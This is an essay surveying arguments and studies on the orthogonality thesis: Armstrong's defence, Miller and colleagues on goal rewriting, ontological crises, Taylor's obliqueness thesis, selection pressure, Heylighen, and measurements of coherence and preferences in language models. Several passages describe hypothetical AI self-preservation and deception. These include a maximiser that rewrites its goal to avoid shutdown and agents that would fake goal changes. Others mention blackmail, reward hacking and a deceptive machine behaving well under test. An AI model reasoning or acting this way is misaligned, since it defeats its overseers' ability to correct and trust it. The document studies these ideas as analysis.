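Bostrom's own exception to the orthogonality thesis was a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid. Stuart Armstrong (2013) defends the thesis at length in *General purpose intelligence*, but he begins by saying that it is false if taken literally. It is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be an idiot, or to impress people who wanted it to be one, would have become intelligent.

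Armstrong also imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for the being it would be if it were more intelligent. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to do basic arithmetic has a true statement it can't prove. Becoming the more intelligent being wouldn't help the agent, because that being couldn't prove its own Gödel statement.

Some goals are also too large for the agent. An agent can't function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down or five years to consult. A simple mind can't hold a very complicated goal, so the corner of Bostrom's graph that pairs the two is empty.

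Armstrong therefore defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as it is of manageable complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. The goal of making paperclips meets both conditions.

### What a denial would commit us to

Armstrong then argues that anyone who claims no efficient machine could have a certain goal G must also accept three consequences. A being with goal G and unlimited time and computing power would fail to design a machine, small enough to exist in our world, that pursues G well. A human society that spent a million years on the project would fail too, and no course of training or evolution could produce such a machine by accident. These consequences show how much the original claim asserts, but Armstrong acknowledges that they aren't separate evidence against it, because they all follow from it.

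Armstrong first used AIXI as the unlimited being, but a reader pointed out that AIXI can only maximise a signal in its own senses, not the number of paperclips in the world. Armstrong accepted the correction, which invalidates his proof that an ideal agent exists for every goal. It does not affect the challenge to name a goal G and explain why nobody could build an agent with that goal.

For machines of roughly human ability, Armstrong relies on the fact that people will do almost anything as a means to an end. A person with a gun to their head will fill in forms or walk dogs with great care, and the threat doesn't make them any less intelligent. An engineer could build both the threat and the threatened into one program, with a simple component that checks progress towards G and punishes the rest of the program for failing. The whole program would then pursue anything that the component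 could measure. But the threatened part would still aim only to avoid punishment, and if it became much cleverer than the component, it would have a strong reason to disable the component. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike mind would come to share the goal, as hostages sometimes come to sympathise with their captors, but other kinds of mind may not.

Armstrong distinguishes two ways his thesis could fail for superintelligences. Under incompleteness, there are some goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. Under convergence, nearly all human-designed superintelligences end up with one of a few goals. Convergence would have to occur even if designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong also asks why designers who can't get the goal they aim for should all end up with the same few goals, since ordinary mistakes would produce a wider range.

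His best-known argument concerns oracles, meaning superintelligent systems that only answer questions accurately. Someone could connect an oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI would propose actions, use the oracle to predict the result of each, and choose the one that yielded the most paperclips. Anyone who believes in convergence must therefore say that nobody can build an oracle, or that it would stop working when connected to an AI with the wrong goal. This is a strong argument against convergence, but the combined system may be less capable than it seems. The oracle only evaluates plans, so the system would miss brilliant plans that the human-level AI never proposed, unless the oracle could also suggest plans.

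One reader suggested how goals might converge. Perhaps a machine can't improve itself beyond some point without philosophical ability, the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody knows how to formalise, and perhaps this ability leads anyone who has it to choose the same goal. As evidence, the reader said that the creatures best at rethinking how to make decisions also seem most inclined to rethink their goals, possibly because they dislike arbitrariness in general. Another reader asked how avoiding an arbitrary goal would help an agent achieve the goal it already has. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show only that convergence is very unlikely.

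Under this proposal, the ability to change goals at least does something a paperclip maximiser would need done. But most of the evidence for the proposal comes from humans, who rarely have a definite final goal to protect.

Armstrong expects the thesis to matter less as engineers learn how they will build such machines. By then, he says, the machines will probably have either the goals their designers wanted or goals that result from specific errors. Until then, the range of possible goals remains wide because the method is unknown.

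### Changing a goal to influence others

A paperclip maximiser will judge a new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and will usually reject it. Häggström's maximiser made an exception when a more powerful machine threatened it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that such exceptions could be common wherever an agent has to deal with others.

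For example, suppose a paperclip maximiser's programmers can read its utility function, and there is a 90% chance they will switch it off. If they don't, it will make a million paperclips. Keeping its goal therefore yields an expected 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 paperclips. If it instead rewrites itself to give half the weight to what the programmers want, they will let it run, and it will make 400,000. Judged by its present goal, it should rewrite itself, because that produces more paperclips. A promise to behave wouldn't be enough, because the programmers know it would break the promise as soon as it no longer feared them.

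Miller and colleagues name three conditions that usually have to hold for an agent to change its own utility function. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others will treat it, and the others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. For example, if two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that has visibly made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents would get nothing. An agent that wants more green paperclips and expects enemies could even make itself loathe green paperclips, so that its enemies would make them to hurt it.

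An agent can change its goal in steps that are each rational at the time and end up with a goal it would have rejected at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that allies with a thumbtack maximiser. To win each other's trust, both rewrite themselves to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If war would leave them with a million of each, and surrender would bring three million thumbtacks and no paperclips, surrender is better by their shared goal. The former paperclip maximiser therefore ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by including in the first change a resolve never to accept a later one that it would have rejected under its original goal. Its ally would also have wanted later changes to be difficult,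 because it would have little reason to trust a partner that could easily stop valuing thumbtacks.

How much an agent changes its goals depends on its surroundings. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no need to change them. An agent with a few strong neighbours will probably make some changes. Miller and colleagues expect the most drastic changes in an extremely competitive world, where many machines need the same scarce resources, a slight disadvantage is fatal, all have the same technology, and they can't agree to compete less. Each machine could then gain a little by giving more weight to being a good ally or a frightening enemy, and less to what it first wanted. Machines that refused would not survive. The survivors might all have nearly the same utility function, or there might be a stable mixture of aggressive and passive types. Even then, the paperclip maximiser would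 probably still care somewhat about paperclips if it had protected itself early on.

The three researchers present this as a violation of the orthogonality thesis, because a smarter agent understands bargaining better and so would change its goal differently. But it contradicts only the claim that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept that each combination is possible in some environment and don't dispute that a machine could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. The staple maximiser would make the same changes for the same reasons. Neither machine discovers anything wrong with its goal, and both would rather fake the change if they could do so without being caught.

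### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Learning can unsettle a goal even when no other agent is involved. A machine might have the goal of making two distant bells ring at exactly the same moment. It then learns from relativity that observers in relative motion can disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous, without either being wrong. It now has to decide which observer's frame of reference to use, because its original goal doesn't specify one.

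An agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions using an ontology, or model of its environment, and its utility function may refer to things in that ontology. If the agent replaces the ontology, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it must resolve this before it can plan. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, argues that agents need a definite procedure for resolving it, and tests some possible procedures on examples.

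One procedure is to translate backwards. The agent looks for a rule φ that matches each state in the new ontology with a state in the old one, using what it knows about how its actions affect both. It can then score a new state x by

U′(x) = U(φ(x))

where U is the old utility function. The difficulty is that several translations may fit everything the agent has seen. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser used to think of the world as made of solid objects, and now describes it in terms of atoms and forces. It can choose between 1,000 ordinary steel clips, 50,000 clips a few atoms thick that are too weak to hold paper, and a million clips in a detailed simulation.

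| What "paperclip" becomes | Steel clips | Flimsy clips | Simulated clips | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms arranged in the right shape | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0 | Flimsy |
| Atoms that can hold paper together | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Steel |
| Any pattern that behaves like a steel clip, real or simulated | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | Simulated |

All three translations are equivalent for steel clips, the only kind the agent had encountered before. The old goal doesn't determine which translation to use, because the agent had never needed to distinguish between them.

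Jessica Taylor uses this problem to argue against the strong form of orthogonality. Agents express their goals in terms of an ontology, and more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, so she expects intelligence and goals to be correlated. Goals would be easy to translate if a new theory only added detail, as a better map of a house might add the furniture. But advances in physics can be more like finding that the house has extra rooms, connected in ways the old map didn't allow. Someone then has to decide how to stretch the old map to fit. Taylor suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to care about at around human intelligence but a more awkward concept above it.

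A machine might avoid the crisis by keeping its first ontology and describing new physics in the old terms, so that its utility function still applied. But if the old terms were too crude for the new physics, the machine would become more and more confused, which would limit its intelligence. It could also act like a person who sincerely wanted to keep making diamonds while learning more physics. That person would have to make some arbitrary decisions about what counted as a diamond, but would probably go on making something of that general sort.

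A goal based on a false picture of the world may not survive learning, because some goals have no equivalent in a more accurate picture. Miller and colleagues mention a machine that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then learns that heaven doesn't exist. The paperclip maximiser's goal is more likely to survive, since steel clips exist under every theory. That goal may become less definite or change in an odd way, but none of the three translations in the table is wiser or kinder than the others.

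### Taylor's oblique middle ground

Taylor also rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, the view that intelligence leads every agent to the same goal, because an agent can meet every known standard of ideal reasoning and still have any of many utility functions. Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making all goals converge. On this view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. Her arguments about useful means and consistent preferences support the same conclusion.

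Her argument from the duality of beliefs and values goes further. In the example of the strike at the steelworks, one agent gave a strike twice as much relative weight as the other did and valued paperclips made during it half as much, yet both agents ranked every plan in the same order. More generally, if we double the weight an agent gives to any set of possible worlds, halve its utility in them, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, the agent will act as before.

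Taken to the extreme, this lets us say that all agents want the same thing. We could describe the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser as both wanting points, with one believing that paperclips earn points and the other that staples do. Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips makes a similar exchange, replacing a strange desire with a strange belief. Taylor argues that since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, and beliefs and values can stand in for each other, intelligence probably affects values too.

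The conclusion doesn't follow for every belief, because intelligence corrects only beliefs that evidence or argument can test. If the points never arrive anywhere the agent can check, it can't learn by observation whether paperclips earn them, so the belief can stay fixed as easily as a desire could. Taylor anticipates this objection and considers the argument weaker than the one from consistency. She answers that we can't cleanly separate the beliefs that change on reflection from those that don't.

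She illustrates this with logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which many programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets when it can, and the prices serve as probabilities. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and their probabilities can settle at different values depending on how the market started, which counts against full convergence. But even these probabilities aren't fixed from the start. They shift over time to fit better with the others, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. If someone added symbols for the utility of outcomes to the mathematics, the market's estimates of utility would shift in the same way.

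That describes an agent that is still working out its utilities. A designer could instead give the agent a short program that counts paperclips, and use logical induction only to predict the program's output. The predictions would then change while the program stayed the same. Taylor doubts that such simple divisions would last, because researchers have repeatedly found that a powerful search inside such a system can produce a subprocess with its own aims. This is a good reason to expect trouble in practice, but the evidence covers only the designs people have tried.

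She also observes that people who think more about ethics seem more willing to accept some counterintuitive conclusions, such as the idea that most of us are too afraid of losing a bet. As people think, they notice symmetries between cases and adjust their values to respect them. An agent that already counts every paperclip equally has fewer such adjustments to make.

Taylor guesses very roughly that values are about three degrees from full convergence, but admits that she doesn't know exactly what question she is answering. Even if she is right, two superintelligences could want different things.

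### Goals under competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts Taylor's point about beliefs and values, but claims that the changes have a direction. Its argument comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that under enough competition, any agent comes to want supposedly instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and greater ability, for their own sake. For instance, animals evolved curiosity because it helped them survive, and people now study distant galaxies out of curiosity alone. Intelligence is the greatest of these instrumental goals because it improves all the other means.

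The argument is about agents that "arise, persist, self-improve, and compete in rich environments". Under those conditions, a paperclip maximiser faces difficulties that a system devoted to intelligence supposedly avoids. It must preserve its concept of a paperclip whenever it revises its understanding of physics, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. It must also hold off rivals that don't face these difficulties.

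How much this matters depends on whether the system has to keep using resources to look after its goal. Suppose two systems could each double their resources every year, but one loses 1% of its total each year to looking after its goal. After ten years it has 90% as much as its rival, after a hundred years 37%, and after a thousand less than a twenty-thousandth. A small recurring loss can therefore decide a very long contest, but it hardly matters in a short one. If the maximiser could define "paperclip" once, store the definition and spend the next thousand years acquiring resources, it would lose resources to its goal only once and would never fall far behind.

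A system devoted to intelligence has problems of its own. Its goal also needs translating when its ontology changes, and the measures in this report define intelligence differently even within one ontology. Such a system might also use energy on thinking that brings no competitive advantage, because it values thinking for its own sake. A rival that treated thinking as a means could stop when more thinking was no longer useful. According to the essay, a paperclip maximiser can pursue science without valuing it for its own sake, but this arrangement probably wouldn't survive reflection and unexpected events. The essay doesn't give enough support for the second claim.

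Five results would count against the author's view, or reduce its importance:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary inherited goals without drifting towards keeping their options open.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow, rigid targets in complex environments.
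- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems.
- A single system locks in a crude goal before competition has time to act.

The first four would be evidence against the theory. The fifth could happen even if the theory were right, and the author considers it the most serious difficulty. Selection needs competitors, so a paperclip maximiser that defeated all its rivals early could keep its goal. The author replies that it would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants, all of which take intelligence. In the discussion, the author adds that dominant powers such as Rome and the British Empire never escaped competition permanently.

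But a lone maximiser could need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake, and could keep only as much as the work required. Empires also had to pass on their aims to each new generation, while a program can copy its goal exactly and check the copies against one another.

A reader of the essay doubted that competition favours intelligence. The reader argued that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and that programs that used few resources, copied themselves quickly and took useful tricks from one another might overwhelm a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, which evolve slowly, but the reader's programs would adapt much faster.

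Other readers objected that the essay attacked the wrong claim. Yudkowsky's strong form is about designing a mind from scratch. It doesn't claim that all goals are equally likely to emerge from competition, an idea these readers thought was obviously false. They were right that the essay doesn't refute the strong form. But it does address people who cite orthogonality as a reason to expect crude goals from real training. The essay calls this expectation "empirical orthogonality", and it would have been clearer to use that name for its target.

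Competition separates the test agents to some extent. It would quickly eliminate the agent that wants to cease existing, and would put the agent with circular preferences at a disadvantage if its rivals were willing to trade drinks with it. It would favour neither the paperclip maximiser nor the staple maximiser, unless one product were more useful in a conflict.

### The argument from evolved minds

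Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also starts from natural selection but reaches a much more reassuring conclusion about present AI. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things. When an animal spits out something bitter, it is both predicting that the food is poisonous and judging that it is bad. Evolution added many such mechanisms, each for a different kind of danger or opportunity, and never combined them into a single utility function.

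Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs something similar because it can't examine everything that might be relevant to a decision, a difficulty known as the frame problem. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent therefore needs values to decide what deserves attention, and Heylighen concludes that a machine with one rigid goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities. His example is a paperclip maximiser that tries to eliminate every obstacle, from termites and rust to meteorites, and never gets through them all.

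The best chess programs suggest a flaw in this argument. They have a single goal, winning, but they don't examine 10^88 sequences. They estimate which positions are promising and ignore nearly everything else. Heylighen accepts that such shortcuts exist, but says they tend to work only for particular kinds of problem, and that a general method would need a way to judge each step in its context. A paperclip maximiser could learn to judge steps in context too. It would learn to notice steel prices and ignore birdsong, because only steel prices affect production. It would then judge relevance by its goal, and wouldn't need to share any human values. It also wouldn't have to eliminate every obstacle, since people run factories without a complete list of what could go wrong.

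Heylighen thinks that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn to predict text that people wrote and so absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not continue with "a type of motor sport". He says that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would likewise never suggest using human flesh, except perhaps because it had read about Bostrom's thought experiment.

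This shows that a common way of building AI transmits goals and knowledge together, which matters for predicting what engineers are likely to produce. But people also write about murderers and fraudsters, and a model that can predict what such people say has learned something about how they think. Heylighen himself wants developers to add safeguards, because criminals may ask a model for help, and a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He also describes reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its reward instead of doing what its designers intended. The more developers train a model on rewards for completing tasks, the less its behaviour depends on what a human would plausibly write next.

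Heylighen and the essay on selection pressure agree that selection shapes goals, but they differ on what does the selecting. Heylighen says that people currently keep the systems that are useful to them, which favours eagerness to please over any desire for power. He thinks this would change if AI agents could reproduce independently and their copies varied. Selection would then favour whatever made the most copies, and the agents might compete with humans for electricity. By Land's argument, the winners would value intelligence above everything else. Heylighen compares the agents to a computer virus, which spreads very well without being intelligent, though he expects them to be far more dangerous than a virus because they would be intelligent.

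## What has been measured in people's judgements and in language models

Most predictions about what happens to a machine's goals as it gets smarter rest on thought experiments or comparisons with evolution. Since 2023, researchers have also tried to collect some data. They can't test a superintelligence yet, so they study things that already exist and ask whether the smarter ones behave more as if they had a single goal, and whether their preferences are more consistent. The paperclip story depends on something like this being true, because a machine whose goals kept changing would be poor at maximising paperclips.

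### People's rankings

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubted this assumption because people seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. In 2023 he tested the idea by surveying a small group of researchers he knew. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) restates the survey's design. One person listed machine-learning models, another non-human organisms, a third well-known people, and a fourth institutions such as companies and governments, for a total of 60 entries. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and another six sorted them by coherence.

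The first question was "How intelligent is this entity?" Raters had to judge what the entity was capable of and try to ignore how effectively it used its intelligence. The second question had several wordings. Raters had to judge how well they could explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimise "a single fixed utility function", how well it matched a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis and gave each of them the list in a random order.

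The more intelligent one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other group tended to judge it. This held among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike. The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings for coherence differed widely, so they may not all have interpreted the question about coherence in the same way.

The wording makes this likely, as one reader pointed out in the discussion below *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 post by the LessWrong user RobertM. The first two wordings suggest something with one specific goal, so a thermostat does better than Google. The last wording is about parts that work against each other, as when somebody keeps making the same resolution and abandoning it. A person who cares about their family, music and justice would do badly on the first wording even if these concerns never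 conflicted. The paperclip maximiser would do very well on all the wordings.

Sohl-Dickstein called his survey a pilot and suggested another way it could mislead. A crow may be just as consistent as a sea anemone, but we understand less of what it does because it is smarter.

He also pointed out that a smarter entity could be less consistent and yet more effective. Suppose one entity has a capability of 10 and applies 90% of it to its aims, while another has a capability of 100 and wastes 60% of it. The second still applies 40 units to its aims, compared with 9 for the first. So even if the raters were right about everything, the survey wouldn't show that a smart but inconsistent machine is harmless.

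### Splitting errors in two

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements of language models. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the intended one. Variance is how much its separate answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from the scatter:

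Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0. A model whose answers are right on average, but scattered, scores 1.

The coding experiments give the simplest example. The model tries to repair a piece of software, and automatic checks test the result. Each check counts as 1 if the software passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the software passes a certain check in 21 of 30 attempts, an average of 0.7. The error is then 0.3, the squared bias is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3 = 0.7.

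| Attempts passed, out of 30 | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 21 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single check, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that nearly always passes has a higher error-incoherence than one that nearly always fails. With many checks, it is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to the checks the model fails more often, so it can rise or fall as a model improves. If a model always passes nine checks and always fails the tenth, its error-incoherence is 0. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a different formula, based on the probabilities the model assigns to the options, but it divides the error in the same way.

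Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of openly available models. They note that these were frontier models in the summer of 2025. By October 2026, the models were about a year and a half old.

The tasks included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and coding tasks from SWE-bench. The researchers also asked the models about matters such as their own survival. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge tests, they used ten sets of sample questions and took three answers with each set.

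### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. In every setting, scatter made up a larger share of the model's error when it reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions usually take longer, so this could be an effect of difficulty. To check, the researchers divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their error-incoherence was much higher.

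Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the extra reasoning gives the model more chances to notice a mistake and go back. Averaging several answers also helped, since the variance of an average of ten independent answers is a tenth of the variance of one. But they point out that a machine acting in the world often can't undo its actions and take an average.

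The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Error-incoherence also fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error.

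The team also trained small models, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended closer to the target, and bias shrank much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

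Based on these results, they suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. But they also worry that if developers rewarded the wrong goal by mistake, bias towards that goal would come to dominate as models improved.

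### What a share of error leaves out

RobertM, an early critic of the paper, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model is rarely wrong, but nearly all its error comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1. Such a high score doesn't seem to be a reason to believe that the model won't pursue goals of its own. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, although it isn't pursuing any goal.

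One of the researchers accepted the point about the broken model but thought that the nearly perfect one would be good news. If it pursued a goal that nobody had trained into it, the researcher argued, that goal would differ from one copy to another and from one moment to the next. This follows only if the tests would have revealed the goal. A model with the goal of making paperclips would answer science questions as well as it could if good answers might get it control of a steel mill. Its mistakes would come from gaps in its knowledge and could scatter as much as any other model's, so its error-incoherence would be evidence about its knowledge of chemistry but not about its goal.

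RobertM objects, for a similar reason, that the paper assumes machines won't be deceptive. The researcher replied that a deceptive machine's behaviour would clearly show up as bias, since it would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome. That's right once the machine acts on its goal, but it would behave well in a test.

Varied behaviour can also come from a consistent goal. Another reader of the post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose choices follow a pattern will lose to anyone who spots it. A player who chooses at random, with equal odds for each move, still wants to win every game, but comparing their moves across games would show a lot of variance.

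RobertM objects that the bias in the experiment with the small imitators came from inability, not from aiming at the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues report that the smaller models reached a point where they could no longer follow the correct path and stagnated. As with the man who misses his train, we can't tell from the result alone whether the aim or the ability was at fault, even if we call the distance "bias".

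RobertM also thought that the paper overstated the effect of size, since in most of the experiments error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew. With the Gemma3 models, for example, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The reply was that this depends on how one weighs the experiments. The survey and the small imitators both showed a clear rise with intelligence or size, and only the language models gave a mixed result. I don't think the survey should count for much, given how little its raters agreed about coherence.

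The two sides came closer to agreeing on the measure's name. In the discussion under RobertM's post, a member of the team agreed that calling it "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The team member also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", but its abstract still includes the prediction that AI systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

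A further objection, from *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, is that the strongest finding, the link with reasoning length, may come from the questions. On a question with four options, for example, a short argument might make only option A look right, while longer arguments could make a plausible case for A, C or D. Long attempts would then spread over more options than short ones, whoever is answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the effect would occur within each question.

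If this is right, the link could still be useful for forecasting, since people will keep giving models hard questions that take long arguments, but it would be weaker evidence that a model loses track of its aims as it thinks. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises a different objection, that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

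### Preferences from forced choices

Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers and check whether its answers are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

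This gave them a probability for each pair instead of a flat preference. With 500 events there are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the pairs likely to be most informative. The researchers then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of each event varies around an average μ with a variance σ², and the probability that the AI chooses x over y is

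P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0, each with a variance of 0.25. The difference divided by its spread is 1/√0.5, or about 1.41, so the AI should choose the parrot about 92% of the time. If a single set of averages and variances predicts choices that the researchers held back, the AI's preferences fit together well.

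Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, all more than a year and a half old by October 2026. Larger models were more decisive, answered more consistently when the question changed form, and had fewer circular preferences. A model choosing at random between each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three events, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%, about what a model would get if it followed a fixed ranking 99% of the time on each pair. Circular preferences were also less common in models with higher scores on MMLU, so consistency rose with capability as well as size.

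This fits Jessica Taylor's claim that only capable agents can come close to satisfying the axioms of consistent preference. But it seems to contradict the raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, who thought the smarter AI models were less coherent.

The models' preferences could be consistent without being sensible. Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued AIs above humans, even though developers had tried to control what the models said. We couldn't have predicted this from the cycle rate.

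### Whether the wording creates the preference

People often choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and language models may too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) sets out a way to test this. It compares the preferences a model states in general terms with its choices in detailed situations, and varies the wording of those situations. In one version of a choice between medical treatments, 100 people "are saved", and in another, 200 "die". If there are 300 patients, these results are the same, so a model that cares only about the result should choose the same treatment both times.

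Mazeika and colleagues deal with such effects by averaging over them. A model that always picks the first option will choose each event half the time across both orders, so it looks indifferent between a parrot and a goldfish. It might be more accurate to say that it has a habit of picking option A and no preference about pets. This matters less for large models, since they are much more decisive after the averaging. But averaging can't show that a preference would hold outside a quiz-like setting.

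### Whether a preference makes a model try harder

A model that really wants an outcome should be willing to do something to get it. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced choices with outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved in a particular group. A fitted utility function predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and area. So the central result of *Utility Engineering* holds for models from 2025 and 2026.

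Next, they gave each model a writing task: an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese. They told it that the task was part of a competition, and that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. This outcome was sometimes near the top of that model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom. A panel of three other models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

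| What changed in the prompt | How often the panel preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made practically no difference. The researchers put the true rate between 48.7% and 53.6%, a range that includes an even split, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could do better, since an appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also responded to what the sponsor would pay for, and wrote worse when it was plainly harmful.

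In Zhou and Ackerman's study, seven models were consistent in their stated choices about which lives to save, but put no more effort into saving those lives. A paperclip maximiser would have worked harder to get paperclips. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices shouldn't count as evidence that the preferences motivate a model or affect what it does elsewhere.

I can think of two reasons for caution. A model may not believe the sponsor is real, in which case even a strong desire would give it no reason to try harder. Writing an essay for a prize is also an unusual way to act on a preference. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice the models gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So a preference might affect what a model recommends but not how hard it works.

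The drop in quality for harmful outcomes may have a simpler explanation than a desire to prevent harm. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing could be a partial refusal. They removed outright refusals before the comparison, but partial ones would have stayed in.

### Do more capable models share preferences?

If intelligence corrects goals, very capable systems should end up with similar goals. Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models have more similar utilities, a pattern they call utility convergence. On its face, this is the best evidence so far for Armstrong's convergence, in which nearly all superintelligences would have one of a few goals.

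A more mundane explanation is that the models learned from much the same text. Developers collect huge amounts of writing from the internet, then train their models to be assistants with similar manners. Larger models learn more of what is in the text, including its writers' values, as Heylighen argued. They should therefore come to resemble one another even if intelligence had no effect on their values.

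The Center for AI Safety, where most of the researchers work, presents the results in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48* as a challenge to the view that a model's answers only reflect biases in its training data. But training data can produce consistent preferences as easily as muddled ones, just as a child who learns all their opinions from one newspaper may have very consistent opinions.

Research on mistakes supports the more ordinary explanation. Hägele and colleagues cite several studies in which larger and more capable models made more similar errors. Intelligence is unlikely to be the reason that models give the same wrong answers about chemistry, for example. The shared errors probably have a common source, which could also give the models similar preferences.

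This is compatible with the finding that errors become more scattered on long tasks. Two models can both alternate between options B and D on the same question, so their errors are similar even though each model's answer varies from one attempt to the next.

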